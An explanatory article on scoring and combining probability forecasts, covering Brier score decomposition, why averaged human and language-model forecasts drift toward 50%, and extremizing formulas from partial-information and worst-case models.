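# Hedging, underconfidence and extremizing in human and language-model forecasts

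## What makes a forecast hedged, underconfident or uninformative?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number from 0% to 100%, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government falls before June. Meteorologists were scoring such forecasts by 1950. Forecasts of political events drew wide attention later, mainly through the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 with the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Many people answered the same questions, so the organisers needed a way to combine their answers into one probability.

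The obvious way to combine several people's forecasts is to average them, but the average tends to be too close to 50%. Events to which a crowd gives 70% may happen 80% of the time. A common remedy is extremizing, or moving the average away from 50%, usually by the amount that would have worked best on past questions. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, review work since 1978 in which extremizing made averages significantly more accurate. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that language models also often answer 60% where something like 85% would be right, and they suspect that training is the cause.

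However, a forecast near 50% isn't necessarily faulty, because the forecaster may know very little. Distinguishing this case from faulty forecasts requires a way to score forecasts and a way to break the score into components.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a rough benchmark for an uninformative forecaster. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice the modern ones.

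Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was trying to solve a problem of incentives. Under many scoring systems a forecaster could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what he thought the weather would do. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they actually believe. The Brier score has this property, and the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the loss they should expect is

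q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last part depends only on the belief. The part before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any departure from the belief worsens the expected score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a rule *strictly* proper if reporting the true belief is the only way to get the best expected score, and the Brier score meets this stronger condition.

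Squaring the error affects whether forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson compare the Brier score with a linear score, which uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Under the linear score, a forecaster who believes 80% expects to lose 0.32 by reporting 80% but only 0.20 by reporting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson call any gap between belief and report hedging, in either direction. In work on crowds and language models, the word usually refers more narrowly to reporting a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster's own evidence supports. This kind of hedging worsens the expected Brier score. A forecaster who believes 80% should expect to lose 0.04 more by reporting 60% than by reporting 80%, so the motive must be something other than the score, such as a fear of being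 confidently wrong in public.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier ran an early calibration check on 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so the forecasts in that range were too extreme. Underconfidence is the opposite fault, in which stated probabilities are closer to 50% than the observed frequencies are.

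Resolution is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If it rains equally often after forecasts of 30% and 70%, the difference between the two numbers carries no information about rain, and resolution is zero.

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into a part for each of these qualities and a part for the questions themselves:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

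The split follows from the identity above. Put all forecasts with the same stated value p into one group, and let f be the fraction of events in that group that happened. The average score in the group is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaged over all groups, the first part is the calibration term, which meteorologists call reliability. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If b is the overall frequency of events, the average of the second part can be split again into the outcome uncertainty, b(1 − b), minus the resolution, which is the average of (f − b)². *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) takes the same two steps in terms of variances.

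Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the parts more practically, as differences between Brier scores. The calibration term is how much a forecaster's score falls when each stated probability is replaced with the frequency at which events given that probability happened. The resolution term is how much lower this recalibrated score is than the score from always stating the overall frequency. The method needs plenty of data. If every forecast has a different value, each group holds one event, each frequency is 0 or 1, and the recalibrated record looks perfect whether or not the forecaster knew anything. Analysts avoid this by sorting forecasts into a few bins or fitting a smooth curve.

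Outcome uncertainty is outside the forecaster's control, but it has a large effect on raw scores. It is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does. On the second set of questions, a forecaster can score 0.09 with no resolution by saying 10% every time. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions is therefore risky. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a fairer test, which is whether resolution exceeds the calibration term. A forecaster beats a constant forecast of the overall frequency only when it does.

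### A compressed forecast and an empty one

Suppose that half the events on a long list each have an 80% chance of happening, and the other half each have a 20% chance. One forecaster can tell the two groups apart but gives 60% to each event in the first group and 40% to each event in the second. These forecasts are underconfident, since 80% of the events given a 60% chance happen. Their average Brier score is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20.

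Another forecaster gives every event on the list a 50% chance. Half of the events happen, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The forecasts also pass the simplest test of coherence (agreement with the laws of probability), since 50% for an event and 50% against it add up to 100%. The forecaster's score is 0.25.

| Forecasts for the two kinds of event | Calibration term | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
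|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If forecasts are judged on calibration alone, a forecaster who gives the base rate for every event can score better than one who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Brier noted this problem in 1950. He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful, because one also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories.

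The last row of the table shows that a forecaster who claims certainty about these events scores 0.20, the same as one who says 60% and 40%, so readers can't tell from the total score alone whether forecasts are overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence can do more damage to the score, however. When half of all events happen, an underconfident forecaster who stays on the right side of 50% always scores better than 0.25, because the stated number is nearer to the true frequency than 50% is. An overconfident forecaster can score worse than 0.25. For example, someone who says 100% and 0% when the true chances are 60% and 40% scores 0.40.

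### Repairing the compressed forecast

Extremizing usually works on log odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% has odds of 4 and 60% has odds of 1.5. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 40% is −0.41, 50% is zero, 60% is 0.41 and 80% is 1.39, while 0% and 100% are infinitely far from zero. The same change in percentage points is larger on this scale when it is closer to 0% or 100%. Even the one-point step from 98% to 99% is larger than the ten-point step from 50% to 60%.

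The standard formula replaces p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is the extremizing factor. One minus this new probability is (1 − p)^a over the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves new odds of (p/(1 − p))^a, and the logarithm of that is a times the old log odds. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor between 0 and 1 pulls the forecast toward 50%. To get from 60% to 80% the factor must be 1.39/0.41, or about 3.4, and the same factor takes 40% to 20%.

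In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2022) trace this formula to Karmarkar (1978). Alur and colleagues show that it is also a special case of Platt scaling, a machine-learning correction that multiplies log odds by one constant and may add another.

In the example, the repair cuts the score from 0.20 to 0.16 entirely by improving the calibration term. Resolution stays at 0.09 because the formula changes the labels on the two groups of events without moving any event between them. More generally, Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can always in principle fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. The formula cannot help a forecaster who always says 50%, because the log odds are zero and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero.

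The correction also helps only on average. One in five of the events with a 60% forecast does not happen, and for each of those the correction raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.64. Peker and Wilkening warn that extremizing usually makes the forecast worse on sets of questions where most people share a mistaken starting point, because the average then lands on the wrong side of 50%.

Powell and colleagues describe extremizing more exactly as moving a forecast away from a prior, the probability that forecasters would give before seeing any particular evidence. If events of some type happen 10% of the time and a forecaster says 20%, the evidence seems to have raised the estimate. Doubling the log odds, which moves a forecast away from 50%, would lower it to 6%, against the evidence. Doubling its distance from the prior would raise it to 30%. The two methods move a forecast in opposite directions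 only when it lies between the prior and 50%, as it does here.

### Why a forecaster might stay near 50%

A forecaster may be able to sort events only into a group that happens 55% of the time and a group that happens 45% of the time. Forecasting exactly those probabilities gives a calibration term of zero, a resolution of only 0.0025 and a score of 0.2475. These forecasts are weak because the evidence is weak, and the right response is to look for better evidence. Applying the factor of 3.4 from the earlier example would turn 55% into 67% and raise the score to 0.26, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. A factor that suits one forecaster can therefore harm another, so it must be chosen using a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

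A hedging forecaster has good grounds for 80% but reports 60%. A colleague might give the same evidence too little weight and sincerely believe 60%. Over many questions their records would be identical, with the same underconfidence and the same score of 0.20, and the same extremizing factor would correct both. Hedging is one possible explanation for an underconfident record, but outcomes alone cannot distinguish it from honest misjudgement. That requires separate evidence of what the forecaster had concluded, such as a private estimate, a bet or, for a language model, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The distinction hardly matters to anyone who only wants better numbers. It matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the cause, because practice with feedback may help a person who misjudges evidence but gives a person who hedges no new reason to be candid.

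With language models, the suspected source is post-training, which is all the training that comes after a model is first trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a post-training method in which developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model toward answers that the second model rates highly. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model cautious about harmful or unfounded output. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes one version that uses demonstrations of refusals and examples filtered by category of harm. The terms overlap because developers also use RLHF for safety, but they are not interchangeable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human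 Feedback* (2025) describes a field that began with RLHF and has since grown into a much broader set of methods, so a finding that post-training shifts a model's probabilities does not show which method caused the shift.

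## Why do averaged human forecasts drift toward 50%?

The average of several people's forecasts can be underconfident even when none of the forecasters hedges. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute this to random error and to evidence being scattered across the group. Random error pulls the average toward 50% because the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%. Scattered evidence has a similar effect because each forecaster allows for what they don't know, while the group as a whole knows more than any one member.

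### Random error on a scale with two ends

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and two judges each misjudge it by 1.5 in log odds, one too high and the other too low. The log odds of 90% are 2.2, so the judges arrive at 3.7 and 0.7, or 98% and 67%. Their errors are equal and opposite in log odds, but their forecasts average 82%. The upward error adds only 8 percentage points because there is little room left below 100%, while the downward error subtracts 23.

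If an event has a 90% chance, and half the judges err upward by 1.5 in log-odds while the other half err downward by the same amount, their average forecast is 82%. For an event with a 10% chance, the same errors produce an average of 18%. At 50% there is as much room above as below, so the errors cancel. A large sample usually gets rid of random error, but a thousand judges with these errors would still average 82% for the first event, because the bias depends on the size of the errors and not on the number of judges.

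Averaging the log odds does remove the bias in this example, since the mean of 3.7 and 0.7 is 2.2, which converts back to 90%. The median, or middle forecast, works for a different reason. Converting log odds to probabilities squeezes the distances between forecasts but never changes their order, so whoever is in the middle stays there. If a third judge makes no error, the forecasts are 67%, 90% and 98%, with a median of 90% and a mean of 85%. (With only two judges the median is the same as the mean.)

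Baron and colleagues say only that the mean of the log odds "arguably" avoids the drift toward 50%. That mean equals the true log odds only if forecasters' errors cancel out on the log-odds scale, and a single forecast of 100% has infinite log odds, so it would outweigh all the others. For the median to match the true probability, it is enough that as many people err upward as downward.

A single person's estimate may contain similar errors. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) models people as estimating probabilities from memories that contain random mistakes. Suppose it rained on 90 of 100 similar days and someone misremembers one day in ten. That person remembers 81 of the wet days and one of the dry days as wet, and so estimates an 82% chance of rain. If it had rained on 60 of the days, the estimate would be 58%, an error of 2 points instead of 8. This fits the finding that people's estimates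 are less accurate when the true probability is closer to 0% or 100%. Taking the median of many such estimates would not correct the error, because each one is already biased toward 50%.

### Evidence that nobody holds in full

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the problem of scattered evidence with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random and flips it, and two forecasters must give the probability that it is the two-headed coin. The odds start even. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair one half the time, so heads doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3.

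If both forecasters saw the same flip, they have the same evidence, so the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the chosen coin and both came up heads, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the right combined forecast is 4/5.

The mean, the median and the mean log odds are 2/3 in both cases. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, since a person who has seen one flip should allow for the chance that another would come up tails. The error arises only when someone combines the forecasts without reducing that allowance, because two separate heads justify a forecast higher than either person's. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows more generally that when people use different information accurately, a method that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts is never efficient in practice.

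If the forecasters saw separate flips, the correct log odds are twice the average, so the extremizing factor should be 2. If they saw the same flip, it should be 1. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so choosing the right factor requires knowing or assuming how much evidence the forecasters share. Formal models of information overlap start from that knowledge or assumption.

The damage to calibration shows up when the game with separate flips is played many times. A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and says 0%. In a typical run of eight rounds, the results are:

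| What the two forecasters see | Rounds | Average forecast | How often the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 5 | 67% | 80% |
| One head and one tail | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, saying 2/3 in six of the eight rounds, and the coin is two-headed in four of those six. Their average is underconfident on both sides of 50%. Satopää and colleagues credit Ranjan and Gneiting with showing in 2010 that averages can be underconfident even when every individual is calibrated. Averaging still improves the Brier score from 0.167 for either forecaster alone to 0.139, but the right combination would score 0.10.

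As a crowd grows, its average forecast becomes more informative but also more underconfident. Suppose a hundred people each see their own flip of the coin. If it is two-headed, everyone's forecast is 67%, and so is the average. If it is fair, about half say 67% and half say 0%, so the average is close to 33%. Anyone who knew how the game worked could almost always identify the coin from the average. Taken at face value, though, either average leaves about a one-in-three chance that it is the other coin.

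Baron and colleagues suggest that the median can help distinguish the two causes, random error and scattered evidence. Random error has little effect on the median, so if a crowd's median forecasts are also underconfident, there must be another cause. If the mean needs a larger extremizing factor than the median, the difference is a rough guide to the amount of random error. But the test can't show that the other cause is scattered evidence, because timidity shared by the whole group would also make the median underconfident.

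They also find that the standard extremizing formula can approximately undo both effects, with different factors for the mean and the median. The correction is only approximate because the factor needed depends on the true chance. In the noise example, restoring 82% to 90% takes a factor of about 1.4. If the true chance is 60%, the same two errors give an average of 56%, and restoring it to 60% takes a factor of about 1.7.

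### Overconfident people, underconfident average

Psychologists had reported for decades that individuals are overconfident, which seems to conflict with underconfident averages. Part of the explanation is that the result depends on the direction of the analysis. Studies of how people revise their opinions started from events of known probability and found people's estimates too close to 50%, while calibration studies started from the estimates, checked how often people were right, and found the estimates too extreme. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by reversing the analysis. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people form a true judgment and report it with random error.

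For example, a judge might assess equal numbers of events with chances of 80%, 50% and 20%. The judge's only error is random, multiplying the odds by 4 half the time and dividing them by 4 the other half.

| True chance | The judge's forecasts | Average of those forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% or 50% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% or 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% or 6% | 28% |

The judge looks underconfident when events are grouped by their true chance, because events with an 80% chance get an average forecast of only 72%. Grouping the same events by forecast makes the judge look overconfident, since every event forecast at 94% has an 80% chance, and every event forecast at 80% has a 50% chance. Very high forecasts are often inflated by error, so the events tend to happen less often than forecast. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

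Suppose many such judges answer the same questions and make their errors independently. Their average forecast is 72% for events with an 80% chance and 28% for events with a 20% chance. Each judge is overconfident and would do better to move toward 50%, but the average is underconfident and needs an extremizing factor of about 1.5. A single judge scores 0.257, slightly worse than someone who always says 50%, while the average scores 0.194, close to the 0.190 of someone who knows the true chances. This happens even though the judges all have the same evidence. If they also held different pieces of evidence, the average would need a larger correction.

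In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) ran two studies of how averages behave when people share evidence and when they do not. In the usual task for such work, people choose the more probable of two opposite statements, for example about whether Cleveland or Cincinnati has more people, and give a confidence between 50% and 100%. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes this task with reference to their paper.

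Ariely and colleagues derived their predictions from a mathematical model of the judges. If the judges' estimates are independent given whether a statement is true, their average should be highly diagnostic, meaning that it separates true statements from false ones very well. If the estimates rest on the same evidence and differ only in random error, their average may be well calibrated. They also predicted a difference between averaging across people and averaging one person's repeated answers. Repeated answers are closer to the case of shared evidence, because a person who answers again mostly draws on the same knowledge.

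The predictions held to a considerable extent even when conditions were not ideal. Averaging the answers of as few as two to six judges improved them substantially. The results fit the two causes of compression. Averaging one person's answers mainly removes random error, which can bring an overconfident person close to calibration. Averaging across people also pools evidence that no individual had taken into account, so the average can be underconfident.

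Harvey (1997) objected to explaining overconfidence away as random error. In his view, researchers who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to use the word for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The objection also matters for averages, because averaging largely cancels random errors across people, apart from the pull toward 50%, but if a whole group is too sure of the same wrong answers, its average will be too sure as well.

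### What individual records show

The largest public set of probability judgments by national security practitioners shows heavy overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, studying at four military education programmes. They made 63,130 judgments, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

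Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but overconfidence worsened their scores more than that knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

Random error could explain some of this, as it did for the invented judge, but not all of it. In one experiment, Friedman randomly varied the direction of each question. For example, some officials gave the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others gave the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, and balanced random error would not change that. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so the officials systematically tended to believe whichever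 statement they read.

Friedman gave a random subset of officials a warning, which took about two minutes to read, showing how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored better on average than the others (0.274 against 0.291), almost entirely because they gave more cautious answers. This result doesn't show what had caused the overconfidence.

The survey measured quick intuitions, and Friedman cautions that officials put more effort into real decisions. However, the officials were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about future events than on the factual ones. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project did much better. In Friedman's comparison, events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials' statements. The volunteers were still somewhat overconfident, but averages of the project's forecasts became more accurate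 when researchers extremized them.

Professional intelligence forecasts can be underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts judged the outcomes. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is the calibration term (0.016) minus resolution (0.182) plus outcome uncertainty (0.240). Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, with stated probabilities about 7.6 percentage points too close to 50% on average.

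An extremizing factor of 2.2 gave the best calibration and cut the calibration term to 0.0018. Mandel and Barnes chose this factor and measured the gain on the same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

Easy questions do not seem to explain the analysts' underconfidence, although the researchers remarked in Policy Options that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions than on easier ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, and also more underconfident on questions of greater importance to policy. In a later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" were again underconfident, and easy topics did not account for the analysts' skill.

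Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts followed a norm of caution because they had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers. That would be hedging if the analysts privately believed higher numbers, but the records contain only their final numbers. Managers also reviewed the forecasts and colleagues often contributed to them, so some of the underconfidence may have come from combining several people's views.

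## How far should an average be pushed out, in theory?

The underconfident average in the coin game is one case of a general theorem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, which means it stays too close to the overall frequency of events.

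A few lines of algebra show why. Let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, m their average, and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Among events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, 70% happen, so y × p averages 0.7 × 0.7 there. Over all events, then, yp has the same average as p², and yq has the same average as q². It follows that ym has the same average as (p² + q²)/2. If m were calibrated too, ym would also have the same average as m². But

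m² = (p² + q²)/2 − (p − q)²/4,

so m² is smaller on average if the two forecasters ever disagree. With unequal weights w and 1 − w, the last term becomes w(1 − w)(p − q)² and the argument still works.

The same shortfall determines the best straight-line correction, the one with the lowest expected Brier score. It multiplies the average's distance from the overall frequency of events by

1 + (mean of (p − q)²) / (4 × variance of m).

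In the coin game with separate flips, the forecasters disagree in two rounds out of eight, by 2/3 each time, so the mean squared disagreement is 1/9. The variance of their average is 1/18, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. This moves an average forecast of 67% to 75%, still short of the correct 80%, and moves 0% to an impossible −25%. This linear correction is crude, but it moves the forecasts in the right direction overall.

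The correction should be larger here when forecasters disagree more, because calibrated forecasters can disagree only if they have different evidence. It moves the average away from the overall frequency of events, which is 50% in the coin game but needn't be in other cases.

### From identical to independent evidence

As in the coin game, the right correction depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If they all have the same evidence and read it correctly, the extremizing factor is 1 however many forecasters there are.

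At the other limit, the forecasters' evidence is conditionally independent. This means that once someone knows whether the event happened, one forecaster's evidence tells them nothing more about another's. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't:

combined odds = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

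If the prior odds are even, each forecaster's odds equal their likelihood ratio. The combined odds are therefore the product of the forecasters' odds, and the combined log odds are the sum of their log odds. That sum is n times the mean for n forecasters, so the extremizing factor for the mean log odds is n. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes this rule as the independent opinion pool and notes that it is equivalent to a "naïve Bayes" classifier in machine learning.

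The rule quickly produces implausible answers as forecasts are added. Five forecasts of 60% combine to 88%, ten to 98% and twenty to 99.97%. Twenty people who lean slightly toward the same answer have usually read much of the same news, so most of their evidence is not independent.

When forecasters share some evidence, each one's log odds are the sum of three parts: the prior, the shared evidence and the private evidence. Adding up n forecasts counts the first two parts n times when they should count once. If the private evidence is conditionally independent, the correct rule is

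combined log odds = sum of the forecasters' log odds − (n − 1) × (log odds from the prior and shared evidence).

Suppose the prior odds are even and two forecasters both say 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If they share no evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If shared evidence doubles the odds and each forecaster's private evidence doubles them again, the combined odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%, and the extremizing factor is 1.5. If they share all their evidence, the answer stays at 80%.

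Even forecasters who share no evidence may need a factor well below n. Suppose they are forecasting the next flip of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one head should give heads a probability of 2/3. If two forecasters have each seen a separate head, the right combined forecast is 3/4, lower than the 4/5 in the game with the two-headed coin. It is lower because the past flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given only the result of the next flip.

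*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives a general formula for cases like this. When each of n forecasters has seen one flip, the formula multiplies the average's distance from 50% by 3n/(n + 2). The multiplier is 1.5 for two forecasters and 2.5 for ten, and it never exceeds 3. If 60% of a very large number of flips were heads, the average forecast would be about 53% and the right answer about 60%. Adding more forecasters would make the estimate of the coin's bias more exact, but it wouldn't make the next flip any less uncertain.

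### The partial-information model

Satopää and colleagues built a model in which forecasters' evidence can overlap to any degree, from not at all to completely. It represents all the evidence that could bear on an event as a pool of many small pieces, some favouring the event and some opposing it. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the total of some part of the pool.

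The model assumes that these totals follow normal distributions. If a forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool and the pieces in it add up to x, the unseen part is centred on zero with variance 1 − δ. The forecaster's probability is therefore

p = Φ(x / √(1 − δ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A forecaster who sees almost nothing says about 50%, and one who sees almost everything is nearly certain and nearly always right. Every forecaster in the model is calibrated.

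To combine the forecasts, the model needs to know how much each person saw and how much each pair have in common. Let x list the totals that the forecasters saw, let c list the fractions of the pool that they saw, and let Σ be the table of pairwise overlaps, with c on its diagonal. The best forecast that anyone can make from the individual forecasts is

Φ(c′Σ⁻¹x / √(1 − c′Σ⁻¹c)).

The numerator is a weighted sum that discounts evidence several people share. The denominator reflects how much uncertainty remains after pooling.

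The formula becomes easier to read if every forecaster sees the same fraction δ and every pair shares the same proportion λ of what they see. It then multiplies the forecasters' average probit by one number. The probit of a probability is the inverse of Φ and behaves much like log odds. The multiplier is

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ).

The quantity γ is an effective number of forecasters. It equals n when they share no evidence and 1 when they share all of it. In a large crowd it approaches 1/λ, so if every pair has half its evidence in common, a huge crowd counts as about two independent forecasters.

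Suppose ten forecasters each see 5% of the pool and all say 60%:

| Proportion of evidence each pair shares | Effective number of forecasters | Probit multiplier | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 68% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 3.8 | 83% |
| 0% | 10 | 13.8 | 99.98% |

Satopää and colleagues describe this as a move from averaging to voting. When the forecasters' evidence overlaps completely, a tenth forecast of 60% adds nothing to the first nine. When there is no overlap, each forecast adds to a running total, like a vote, and people with more evidence have more votes. The multiplier in the last row is larger than the number of forecasters. Adding up the evidence contributes a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 1.38 arises because the group has seen half the pool of evidence, so it is less uncertain than any one member.

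They also prove a more general result, which doesn't require the forecasters to have equal amounts of evidence. They divide the probit of an imaginary forecaster who has all of the group's evidence by the group's average probit. This ratio varies from question to question, but its distribution is centred at 1 or higher. If some forecasters know more than others, a small push outward is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it. However, the ratio can take any value, and it is negative when the average and the imaginary forecaster's forecast are on opposite sides of 50%.

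In practice nobody knows δ or λ, so the model estimates them from the forecasts on a question. It relies on two patterns, that better-informed people tend to give forecasts further from 50% and that people who share evidence tend to give similar forecasts. Satopää and colleagues tested this method on 123 questions answered by 44 superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.132, the mean of the log odds 0.128, and the model 0.123. Compared with the simple average, the model lowered the calibration term from 0.026 to 0.020 and raised resolution from 0.045 to 0.049.

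The second clue is ambiguous because people with separate evidence can also give identical forecasts, as in the two-headed coin example. *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, by Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues, gives an explicit formula for combining two forecasts without estimating these quantities.

The model also fixes the prior at 50%, although only 19% of the events (23 of 123) happened. This simplified the mathematics, and Satopää and colleagues left other priors for later work.

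### Where the factor of √3 comes from

Another approach is to look for a correction that works tolerably well however much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, judged a method by its worst performance across a broad class of situations. They measured how much the method reduced expected squared error compared with the prior, as a percentage of the reduction possible with all the forecasters' evidence. Always reporting the prior scores 0%, and using all the evidence perfectly scores 100%.

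No method can guarantee more than 0% without some restriction on how pieces of evidence combine. Suppose two people each see a separate random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Either bit alone gives no information about the event, so both people correctly forecast 50%. The two bits together determine the outcome, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

The bits are complements, because each is useful only alongside the other. Neyman and Roughgarden consider only evidence that acts as a substitute, meaning that each new piece tends to be less useful to people who already have others. An existing version of this condition, weak substitutes, requires only that the gain in accuracy from a new piece never increases as a group learns more. Under weak substitutes, trusting a randomly chosen forecaster guarantees a share of 1/n, and Neyman and Roughgarden prove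 that no method can guarantee more.

They therefore introduce a stricter condition, projective substitutes. It applies to any two groups of forecasters, A and B, where group A predicts the forecast that group B would make by pooling its evidence. The condition requires that giving both groups one more forecaster's evidence never increases group A's expected squared error in predicting group B's forecast.

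The two random bits fail the test. A person who has seen only the first bit can predict that someone who has seen only the second will say 50%. If both then learn the first bit, the second person knows the outcome, but the first has learned nothing new and can no longer predict the other's forecast.

Under projective substitutes, the plain average guarantees more than a random forecaster does. Someone who also knows the prior can get a better guarantee by using

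new forecast = prior + d × (average − prior).

Here d multiplies a distance on the ordinary probability scale. For n forecasters, Neyman and Roughgarden set it to

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

The formula gives these values:

| Number of forecasters | d | Guarantee with this correction | Guarantee for the plain average | Guarantee for a random forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 76% | 71% | 50% |
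| 3 | 1.42 | 60% | 52% | 33% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| 100 | 1.72 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1% |

As the crowd grows, d rises toward √3, or about 1.73, while the guarantee falls toward zero, roughly as 2.6/n. A large crowd will often do much better than the guarantee. With one forecaster, the formula gives d = 1, so the theorem provides no reason to push out a single calibrated forecast.

A simpler problem shows why d stays small in a large crowd. Suppose the quantity to forecast is the sum of n signals, each with an average of zero. If each of n forecasters sees a different, independent signal, each person's forecast equals their own signal. The average forecast is then 1/n of the sum, so the right multiplier is n. If all the signals are identical, everyone forecasts the sum exactly, and the right multiplier is 1.

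A fixed multiplier d achieves 1 − (1 − d/n)² of the possible improvement in the first case and 1 − (d − 1)² in the second. If d is above 2, the second share is negative, and reporting the prior would have been better. A multiplier that is safe in both cases therefore can't exceed 2, even though the best multiplier in the first case is 100 for a crowd of 100. The best compromise is 2n/(n + 1), which makes the two shares equal.

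Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that, for two forecasters, no method can guarantee more than their 76%. They have no matching proof for larger crowds. The most any fixed multiplier could guarantee is 4n/(n + 1)², or about 4/n, which is well above their 2.6/n. So √3 is the limit of the multipliers for which they proved their guarantee, and a different multiplier might guarantee more.

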